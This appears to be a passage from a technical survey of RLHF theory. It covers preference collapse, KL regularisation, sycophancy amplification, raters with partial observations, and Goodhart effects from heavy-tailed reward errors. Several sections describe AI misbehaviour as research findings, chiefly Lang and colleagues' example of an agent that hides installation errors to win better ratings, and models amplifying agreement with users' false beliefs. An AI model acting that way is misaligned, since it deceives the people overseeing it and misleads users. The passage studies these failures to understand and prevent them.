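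At $\beta = 0.1$, the raters' odds of 7 to 3 are raised to the tenth power and become about 4,800 to 1, so the choice among the three reference policies hardly matters.

Adjusting $\beta$ can't correct both problems. With the 10/90 reference, a $\beta$ of about 0.28 makes the policy give $y_1$ 70% of the time, but another pair of responses would need a different value. With the 90/10 reference, no value works, because the policy never gives $y_1$ less than 90% of the time.

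The A/B/C population shows the same sharpening. With an even reference policy, C's probability falls from 25% at $\beta = 1$ to under 1% at $\beta = 0.1$, although 55% of raters prefer it to A. Part of this drop comes from error in the reward model, because no set of rewards can fit cyclic preferences. In the 70/30 example the rewards are exactly right, so the policy step alone causes the sharpening.

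Xiao and colleagues introduced the term preference collapse for the extreme case. Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents this kind of outcome. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that it does, because the optimal policy gives some probability to every response that the reference policy could produce. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue the reverse from the same formula for the optimal policy. The two papers define collapse differently. The proof rules out a probability of exactly zero, while GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether all high-reward responses have a high probability. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one response about $10^{43}$ times as likely as another, so in practice a user would never see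 the less likely one.

### What happens without a penalty

Removing the KL penalty would not prevent preference collapse, so the penalty is not its cause. Without a penalty, a policy that maximises average reward gives only the response with the highest reward. Xiao and colleagues prove this themselves and illustrate it with a 51/49 split, where the policy never gives the response that the 49% prefer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty counteracts.

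The penalty opposes it in a biased way, as one can see by splitting the penalty into two terms:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big].$$

The entropy term $H(\pi)$ protects minority responses because it is largest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. The other term favours responses the reference policy already tends to produce. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proposes giving the two terms separate weights, say $a$ for entropy and $b$ for the reference policy. The optimal policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{b/a}\,e^{r(y)/a}$. Standard RLHF sets both weights to $\beta$. If preferences are split 70/30 and the reference policy is split 90/10, the optimal policy is split 74/26 with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, compared with 95/5 when both weights are 1.

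### A regulariser that matches the reward model

Xiao and colleagues wanted to achieve preference matching, in which the policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. They looked for a function $R$ of a response's probability that would produce this policy when added to its reward. For a single prompt, the developer maximises $\sum_i \pi_i\,[r_i + R(\pi_i)]$, where the probabilities $\pi_i$ must sum to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another makes no difference, so

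$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i)$$

has the same value for every response. Under preference matching, $r_i$ equals $\ln \pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\ln \pi + \text{constant}.$$

This has to hold for every probability between 0 and 1, because the same $R$ must work for all possible rewards. Integrating and dividing by $\pi$ leaves only

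$$R(\pi) = -\ln \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't affect the optimal policy. $C_1$ adds the same amount to every policy's objective, and so does $C_2/\pi$, because averaging over responses multiplies it by $\pi$ and leaves $C_2$ for each response. Only $-\ln\pi$, whose average is the policy's entropy, affects the optimum. This term is logarithmic because Bradley–Terry rewards are log-odds, and a different model of choice would require a different function.

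Matching requires an entropy weight of exactly 1. A weight of 0.1 would turn 70/30 into 99.98/0.02, just as a small $\beta$ does with an even reference policy. The KL penalty achieves matching only when $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy gives all responses equal probability, which no useful language model does.

When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model, with preference matching, it failed to produce natural text. Its perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words it produces, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF.

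They suspect that the cause is the number of possible responses. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens (words or parts of words), so there are about $10^{47}$ possible sequences of just ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. Suppose the reward model scores each nonsense sequence 20 points below a good response. Matching then makes each one about 500 million times less likely than the good response, but there are so many that the policy would still produce almost entirely nonsense. In standard RLHF, the reference policy rules these sequences out.

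The conditional version of the method therefore uses the reference policy to identify plausible responses. If the reference policy gives a response a probability of at least $\alpha$, the regulariser is $-\ln \pi$. Otherwise, it is the usual KL term with a weight of 1. The optimal policy matches the reward model's relative probabilities among plausible responses, whatever value of $\alpha$ the developer chooses.

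This theorem applies to whole responses, but the experiments used probability thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. A response of a hundred tokens almost never has a probability that high, so the thresholds presumably applied to individual tokens, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Experiments on two small models

In 2024, Xiao and colleagues compared the conditional method with standard RLHF on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, both small by current standards, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For each test prompt, they generated two responses and calculated the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for the pair and the reward model's. A divergence of zero would mean that the two sets of probabilities matched perfectly.

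| Model and method | Divergence | Perplexity | Average length | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, standard | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, conditional matching | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, standard | 1.16 | 6.81 | 110 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional matching | 0.68 | 7.08 | 229 | 1.71 |

The divergence fell by about 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT, though perplexity rose somewhat. The Llama policy was still far from matching the reward model. For comparison, if a reward model is evenly split between two responses, a policy that always gives the same one has a divergence of only 0.69. The new method also more than doubled the length of responses and lowered their entropy, so the output became less diverse by that measure. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method concentrates on text above the threshold.

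The OPT result also had a different target from the one the theory recommends. It comes from a run with $\beta = 0.1$, in which the researchers divided all rewards by $\beta$ and measured the divergence from the enlarged rewards. If the original reward model was well calibrated, this trained the policy towards a 99.98/0.02 split where raters were split 70/30. Xiao and colleagues defend the rescaling by arguing that learned rewards are often imperfect and that $\beta$ can help calibrate them. At $\beta = 1$, the divergence for OPT fell from 1.17 to 0.89, or 24%.

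More basically, the measure compares two particular texts rather than two opinions. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long texts are usually much less likely than short ones. Xiao and colleagues found that the reference policy often gave nearly all the relative probability to one of the two sampled responses, which they suspect is due to differences in length. They treat this imbalance as evidence that preference collapse occurs in practice, but a model could express two opinions equally often and still produce it if one opinion has a single standard wording and the other has a thousand.

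Preference matching also favours answers that can be phrased in many ways. Xu and colleagues found the same flaw in inclusive learning, which has the same target. The reference policy in standard RLHF biases the model toward some opinions, but it also corrects for the number of ways each opinion can be phrased.

### Later evidence on lost diversity

GX-Chen and colleagues point out that collapse can occur even when responses have equal rewards. The optimal policy keeps the reference policy's probability ratio between two such responses at every $\beta$, so a correct but unusual answer stays unusual relative to an equally rewarded common one.

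In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to answer with either 1 or 2 at random, and gave both answers the same reward. In all but one of the standard runs, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model favoured. The formula can't fully explain this, because it gives the same optimum for every run with the same reference policy, yet some runs settled on 1 and others on 2. The training process must have added to the collapse.

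Their remedy changes the reward of every response above a quality threshold so that it cancels the reference policy's preference. If $z$ is a good response chosen as an anchor, any other good response $y$ gets the reward

$$r(z) + \beta\big[\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big].$$

Inserting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives $y$ the same probability as $z$. Many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. But the method doesn't match population shares, because a 51/49 split and a 90/10 split both become 50/50 if both responses pass the threshold.

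GX-Chen and colleagues trained the small chat model Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model and tested it on creative questions. The average number of distinct kinds of answer fell from 4.01 to 3.88 with one standard method, a change well within the margin of error, and rose to 4.62 with the better version of their own method. A measure of variety based on the meaning of responses fell from 0.220 to 0.192 with the standard method and to 0.193 with theirs, so their method added variety by some measures but not by others.

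Diversity can also fall before preference optimisation begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two lines of models, Think and Instruct, through the same three stages of training. Most of the loss in the Think line occurred during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example responses, while most of the loss in the Instruct line occurred during direct preference optimisation. The final stage, reinforcement learning, increased the semantic diversity of the Think models on most tasks. But on a set of school mathematics problems, it removed 37% of the base model's diversity in the Instruct line, as the model concentrated on the most common correct method.

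More uniform text after training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a KL penalty erased minority preferences. Texts can also be worded similarly without agreeing in content. On a creative writing task, the same study found that trained models still produced logically distinct stories, even though the stories' meanings had become more similar overall. For opinions, Xiao and colleagues cite 2023 work by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, in which language models often gave over 99% of their probability to the dominant view. This result resembles preference collapse but doesn't show which stage of training produced it.

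### When optimisation amplifies agreement with the user

The policy step can magnify a bias in the comparisons as easily as a majority preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study language models' tendency to endorse a user's false belief. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. By the formula for the optimal policy, the average of $g$ changes by

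$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

Sycophancy on a prompt increases exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones. Suppose the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing response has a reward 0.5 higher than every correcting one. Agreement rises to 29% with $\beta = 1$ and to 97% with $\beta = 0.1$.

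When optimisation is weak, agreeing responses become more common if their average reward is higher than that of correcting responses, and less common if it is lower. When optimisation is strong, a few outliers can reverse this. Suppose correcting responses all have reward 0, while 95% of agreeing responses have reward −1 and the other 5% have reward 1. Training with $\beta = 1$ lowers agreement from 20% to 11%, but training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to 99.6%, because the policy concentrates on the few agreeing responses with reward 1. Heavy-tailed errors in the reward model would make such outliers more common.

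Shapira and colleagues then trace the difference in average reward to the raters' choices. For every pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one, then average these across pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, these log-odds are reward differences, so their average equals the difference in average reward. This average can be negative even when a majority of raters choose agreement in most pairs. For example, if 60% of raters choose agreement in nine tenths of the pairs but only 1% do in the rest, the average log-odds are −0.09, so weak optimisation reduces sycophancy.

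If the model is misspecified, a positive average doesn't guarantee that agreement gets the higher reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement does get the higher reward if the average exceeds $\varepsilon/[\delta(1-\delta)]$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the mean error in the fitted choice probabilities for these pairs, and $\delta$ is chosen so that all true and fitted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$.

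They suggest that raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of responses that agree with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents agreement from rising is

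$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\;\beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ for agreeing and correcting responses. In the example with a constant reward difference of 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and agreement stays at 20%. They prove that, among policies no more sycophantic than the reference policy, this is the one closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected optimum. It leaves any sycophancy already in the reference policy untouched. It also requires a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement, and a policy trained against a faulty detector could learn to exploit its errors.

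Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong answer or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several responses from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the rewards favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

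These experiments support the account of how optimisation amplifies a bias in the rewards. The researchers did not trace the bias to human raters or train a policy with the proposed penalty. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so stronger optimisation doesn't make a model more sycophantic on every prompt.

### Should a policy match the population?

On factual questions, matching is a poor target. If 70% of raters know the right answer, a matching policy gives a wrong one 30% of the time, while a sharpened policy is almost always right. If 70% share a misconception, a matching policy gives the false answer 70% of the time, and a sharpened policy gives it almost always. Correcting this error requires better evidence about the facts, which neither policy provides. Xiao and colleagues require matching only for prompts whose answer depends on personal opinions or preferences.

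Matching also has a drawback for matters of taste. Suppose 70% of users prefer one style of answer and 30% another, and the model doesn't know which kind of user it is serving. Always giving the majority's style satisfies 70% of users, while matching satisfies only 58% ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$) because it chooses the style at random, regardless of who is asking. Matching may be fairer, since users in the minority get their preferred style 30% of the time instead of never, but asking users which style they want could satisfy everyone.

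Matching is easier to justify when one person sees many responses or when the responses are meant to represent a population. Someone who asks for twenty story ideas would gain little from twenty versions of the most popular one, and a researcher who simulates a survey needs the right percentages. Xiao and colleagues describe a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where a 90/10 split and a 20/80 split would lead to different decisions. Even there, the chain would learn more from one answer that estimated the demand for each dish than from a single randomly drawn recommendation.

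On contested moral or political questions, a matching policy could argue for one side to 70% of users and for the other side to 30%. A response that explains both positions might be acceptable to nearly all of them. If raters on both sides prefer it to one-sided responses, it gets the highest reward, and strong optimisation would make it more common instead of suppressing a minority view. Whether sharpening harms a minority therefore depends partly on which responses the developer shows raters.

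For a population that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit, it is also unclear which shares a policy should match. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose group preference matching, a criterion meant to treat subgroups fairly even when their combined preferences form a cycle. They prove that the resulting target exists and is unique, and that RLHF does not meet it. One simple way to respect the groups is to give each response a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first. In the A/B/C population, a policy that perfectly matched the fitted rewards would instead give A, the largest group's favourite, five percentage points less than that share and B five points more.

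## Can more data or a KL penalty correct for raters who are systematically wrong?

If raters share an error, more comparisons of the same kind only give a more precise estimate of their mistaken judgment. Correcting the error requires information from outside the comparisons. A KL penalty can limit the damage from a wrong reward, but whether it does depends on how the reward's errors are distributed and which responses the data cover.

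### Two worlds with the same comparisons

Suppose raters compare a confident and a cautious answer to a medical question, and 70% choose the confident one. The confident answer may be correct, or it may be wrong and chosen because raters share a misconception. The comparisons look the same in both cases, however many the developer collects. A method that learns from them to give the confident answer with probability $a$ is wrong with probability $1-a$ in the first case and $a$ in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one case the method is wrong at least half the time.

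The earlier proof about average utility had the same structure, but here the raters are mistaken about what the developer wants to know. A KL penalty doesn't help, because the reference policy is also the same in both worlds. The developer needs something that differs between the two worlds, such as a reliable check of the answer or knowledge of how the raters go wrong.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

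*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies raters who judge an AI agent's work from incomplete observations. The rater lacks information in this setting, whereas the reward model lacks it in the hidden-context setting.

Let $s$ be everything that happened, $G(s)$ its true value, and $o(s)$ what the rater saw. The rater has a belief $B(s' \mid o)$ about what could have produced the observation, and chooses with Bradley–Terry noise according to expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF then learns, up to a constant,

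$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(s))}\big[G(s')\big],$$

which is how good the outcome looks to the rater.

In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages during the CUDA installation, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 1 more. The rater sees only the log. If the log shows only the driver installation, the agent either stopped there or hid a failure. The table gives the average values for two combinations of the chance of success and the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure after seeing such a log.

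| Chance of success | Rater's suspicion | Agent's policy | True value | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 50% | 50% | Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 50% | Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | 90% | Install CUDA, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Install CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

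When installing CUDA has a 50% chance of success, the best policy is to install it and log any errors, but RLHF selects the policy that hides them. The rater can't distinguish a hidden failure from a sensible decision to stop and considers the two equally likely, so a hidden failure gets a better rating than a visible one. RLHF no longer favors hiding errors only if the rater assigns a probability above five sixths to a hidden failure.

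If the installation has a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after the drivers. But the suspicious rater reads the short log as a probable cover-up and rates it below an open failure, so RLHF selects an installation that will probably fail.

Lang and colleagues define these two failures in general terms. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which raters overestimate a policy's outcomes, counting underestimates as zero, and let $E^-$ be the average underestimate, defined the same way. Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher $E^+$ and looks better to raters. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower $E^-$ but a lower true value, because it gives up too much performance to show raters its good outcomes. Neither definition requires the agent to intend to deceive.

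They prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal and would reject the truly best one, provided that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The proof follows from an identity. If $J$ is a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value as raters see it, then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

The selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the best policy but a lower $J$, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. It therefore has a higher $E^+$, a lower $E^-$, or both.

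### When knowing the rater's beliefs is enough

A developer who knows $B$ can fit a reward that explains the choices as judgments about partial evidence. Whether this recovers the true values depends on the task. If the values of some outcomes changed, but the changes averaged to zero under the rater's belief for every possible observation, every comparison would come out the same. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices determine the true values, up to a constant, exactly when no such change is possible. Here a change counts only if it can come from a reward for each state, added up over the states the agent passes through.

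In the CUDA example, such a change is possible. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the rater considers both equally likely, adding 100 to the value of success with errors suppressed and subtracting 100 from the value of success with normal logging changes none of the choice probabilities. A policy trained on the altered values would suppress errors. In a simulation of the case with a 50% chance of success, a method that modelled the rater's beliefs correctly still learned to hide errors. In the 10% case it found the best policy, but Lang and colleagues attribute this to luck because the ambiguity remained.

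In another example, the agent installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, the package NumPy. A successful NumPy installation normally adds nothing to the log, so the rater can't tell whether the agent installed NumPy or never tried. The agent can also turn on detailed logging, which raters dislike reading. Standard RLHF skipped NumPy if the rater was trusting and used detailed logging if the rater was sceptical, although a normal installation was best in both cases. Modelling the rater's beliefs corrected both mistakes. The value of stopping after Python can be worked out from other logs that have only one possible explanation. Once that value is known, the value of a silent success can be worked out from the rater's opinion of the ambiguous log.

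If the choices do determine the values, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. But developers don't know what raters believe, beliefs differ between people, and nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling raters' expectations about a few important features instead. A developer could also pay for full observation of some cases, or let raters question the model about what it did. Their simulations used artificial raters and environments with only a few states, so they show that the mechanism can occur but not how common it is.

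### Raters who can see the difference but miss it

Raters may also have all the evidence in front of them and overlook part of it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, from 2026, models this by writing the log-odds of choosing $y$ over $y'$ as

$$\eta + k\,\big(r(y) - r(y')\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward the rater would assign after careful thought. The attention $k \ge 0$ can differ from pair to pair, and $\eta$ is a tendency to choose one response for other reasons, such as its format. An even split may mean that the responses are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that raters don't notice.

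Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even if every majority is right. This happens in the earlier example, where the fit put B above A from majorities of 60%, 60% and 88%. The careful rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and there is no other tendency. Raters easily notice that B is better than C ($k=2$), but mostly miss the larger difference between A and C ($k=0.2$). The percentages violate the loop condition for Bradley–Terry, although all raters have the same values.

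A more flexible model can't solve this, because different combinations of reward and attention can produce the same comparisons. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 would produce the same percentages if $k$ were 0.4 for A against B, 0.04 for A against C and 0.22 for B against C. If $\eta$ can also take any value for each pair, every set of rewards fits the data, including one that puts C first.

If $\eta$ is zero and the developer knows $k$, more data help, but the number of comparisons needed rises quickly as attention falls. The paper proves that identifying the better of two responses with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least about $3.2/(k\delta)^2$ comparisons when $k\delta$ is small, where $\delta$ is the reward difference. Reducing attention to a tenth therefore makes this minimum about 100 times as large, and if attention is zero, no number of comparisons is enough. If $\eta$ favours the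 worse response strongly enough, raters choose it more than half the time, and more comparisons only confirm the wrong answer. For example, with $k\delta = 0.3$ and $\eta = -0.5$, raters choose the better response 45% of the time.

The paper also analyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of a given difference on the log-odds of their choices varied sixfold between people. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times gave some, averaging 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. This supports the earlier suggestion to record decision times. However, the task was perceptual, and the participants were looking for the difference. A rater who never suspects a flaw may also decide quickly, so a short decision time doesn't prove that the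 rater noticed everything.

### Gaikwad's bound on the cost of weak feedback

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, presents a lower bound for feedback that is biased on some prompts. Let $\alpha$ be the share of prompts on which this happens, and $\varepsilon$ the distance between one half and the probability that a rater chooses the better response on them. Two possible worlds differ only in which response is better on these prompts, and $\gamma$ is the average value lost by following the policy suited to the wrong world. After $n$ prompts, every method loses at least

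$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon) \approx 8\varepsilon^2,$$

on average in at least one of the worlds.

The derivation starts from the KL divergence between the data from the two worlds. A comparison on an affected prompt contributes at most $\kappa$ and other prompts contribute nothing, so the total is at most $n\alpha\kappa$. A standard inequality then implies that, if the two worlds are equally likely, any test for telling them apart errs with probability at least $\tfrac14 e^{-n\alpha\kappa}$. This gives the bound if a wrong decision incurs a loss of $\gamma$ in either world.

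However, the paper's description of the feedback doesn't match this proof. In that description, raters choose the better response with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in one world and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in the other. If the better response is X in the first world and Y in the second, raters choose X with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in both, so the data are identical and no method can succeed, as in the medical example. The value of $\kappa$ in the proof instead requires raters to choose the better response with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in both worlds, so that their choices are weak evidence for the better response.

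On that reading, the bound implies that correcting the raters' error takes many prompts, not that it is impossible, since the bound shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. If $\alpha$ is 1% and raters choose the better response 55% of the time on the affected prompts, reducing the loss to 1% of $\gamma$ takes at least about 16,000 prompts. Gaikwad also analyses a method that can identify the affected prompts and takes a majority vote on those alone. By his formula, it would draw about 92,000 prompts on average but need comparisons on only about 920 of them. This is fewer than 16,000 because the method learns more from each comparison by skipping the unaffected prompts, so the $n$ in the lower bound must count all the prompts drawn.

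The model also describes bias oddly. Raters choose at random outside the affected prompts, so the only informative feedback comes from the prompts the paper calls misspecified. If raters instead preferred the worse response on 1% of prompts and nobody knew which ones, a majority vote would repeat those errors no matter how many ratings were collected.

### When rare errors defeat the KL penalty

How much damage a wrong reward does depends on how the policy is trained on it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most implementations as of 2026 still use a KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

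The learned reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is error. The effect of a KL penalty depends on how often the reference policy produces responses with extreme rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-ct}$ for every positive $c$, and light-tailed otherwise.

Suppose the developer changes the policy so that a share $10/t$ of its responses have a reward above $t$, while keeping the relative probabilities of those responses the same as before. This raises the average reward by about 10 or more, whatever $t$ is. The table shows how far the new policy moves from the reference policy when the reward has a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding $t$ is $t^{-3}$, and when it has a light tail, where that probability is $e^{-t}$.

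| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | Rényi divergence of order 2, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises, so a policy can gain any amount of reward with almost no KL divergence. The formula for the optimal policy also fails, because $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy, is infinite for every $\beta$. If true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy must have almost the same average utility as it does. Kwa and colleagues call this unlimited growth in reward with almost no change in utility "catastrophic Goodhart".

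The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together under an ordinary penalty, which might still increase utility. They are more worried about training that keeps the divergence near a fixed target, because the policy can then gain reward by making rare exploits more extreme. A reward model that reads texts of limited length has finitely many inputs, so its rewards are bounded and can't be strictly heavy-tailed. The result is still relevant if they look heavy-tailed over the range that optimisation can reach.

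Kwa and colleagues prove that if tails are light and utility $V$ and error $X$ are independent under the reference policy, the optimal policy achieves the same average utility as optimising $V$ directly with the same $\beta$. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$, and under independence the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of $V$. If utility has no upper bound, its average grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks. This limit makes sense only if the tails are lighter than every exponential, as those of a normal distribution are.

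Independence is a strong assumption, and it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of utility. Suppose utility is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The error has mean 0 and variance 4 for mediocre responses, with utility between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. Under strong optimisation, the most overrated mediocre responses beat the best ones, and average utility approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper uses this example for a policy that accepts any response above a reward threshold and gives the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1 there as well.)

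Two papers describe a range of outcomes from safe to catastrophic. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls Goodhart's law benign if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, so that optimisation remains useful. As the error's tail becomes heavier, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds cases where the goal grows without limit even though its correlation with the measure falls to zero.

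### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models: one with 1.4 billion parameters, and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that the evidence was ambiguous for Starling's scores on random tokens.

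Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the team also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable under Llama that using it for 1% of responses would produce about 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, which is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and both reward models were small and date from 2024 or earlier.

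Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't show that the errors are independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which too much optimisation against small reward models reduced true performance. Light-tailed, independent errors could not cause this, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on utility. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

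Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL penalty with Rényi divergence. At order 2, this is the logarithm of the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under the policy. KL averages the logarithm of this ratio, so it barely increases when a rare response becomes a billion times more likely. The Rényi divergence in the table instead grows as the exploits become more extreme. If rewards have a finite standard deviation under the reference policy, limiting the order-2 divergence also limits how far the average reward can rise.

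Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind for tails that shrink like $e^{-t^\theta}$ with $\theta$ below 1, which are heavy but lighter than the one in the table. In their experiments, which included artificially heavy-tailed rewards and attacks on the reward model, Rényi penalties kept the learned reward closer to the true one than KL did. The guarantee limits how much a policy can exploit the reward, but doesn't ensure that utility rises. Capping the reward instead removes the heavy tail, but can create a new error if large values are real. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid huge losses.

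### Low training error can permit high regret

Bad outcomes can occur without heavy tails. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) studies how a reward model with low training error can lead to high regret, meaning a policy much worse than the best one. For example, suppose good responses have a true reward of 1 and make up 99.9% of the data, while bad responses have a true reward of 0 and make up 0.1%. The reward model scores every good response correctly but gives every bad one a 2. Its average error on the data is only 0.002, but a policy that maximises its reward always gives a bad response.

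A KL penalty prevents this only if it is strong enough. If the reference policy produces responses in the same proportions as the data, bad responses make up 0.3% of the optimal policy's output at $\beta=1$ but 96% at $\beta=0.1$. A policy can draw half its responses from a class that makes up one in a million of the reference policy's responses, with a KL divergence of only about 6.2 nats. Errors in that class would barely affect the average error on the data.

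Low error guarantees low regret if every response is common enough in the data. If each response has a probability of at least $d$ in the data and the average error is $e$, a policy that maximises the learned reward loses at most $e/d$. With $d = 0.001$, an average error below 0.0001 keeps the loss below 0.1. But even if every token had a probability of one half, a particular response of 100 tokens would have a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so no achievable error would make this guarantee useful for free text. A more realistic guarantee requires assuming that the reward model generalises correctly to similar responses, or limiting the policy to responses that are not much more common in its output than in the data.

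*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) cites earlier work that recommends conservative strategies, under assumptions about coverage. A conservative method can lower the estimated reward of responses for which there is little evidence. This helps when the error comes from missing data, but not when raters share a mistake, because the data then contain plenty of evidence for the wrong reward.

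The developer can also collect new comparisons of the trained policy's responses. In the example with 0.1% bad responses, comparisons from raters who can recognise them would quickly correct the reward model. In the CUDA example, new comparisons would not help, because raters with the same logs and beliefs would again prefer the agent that hides its errors.

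## How well do the theorems' assumptions match current training?

Raters often disagree in real datasets, as the theorems assume, although some of the disagreement is random error. Many comparisons have only one label, so the data don't show how the population splits on them. Developers can replace human comparisons with written principles, AI judges or automatic checks, which removes some of the theorems' assumptions but not all.

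### Do raters disagree in substance or by mistake?

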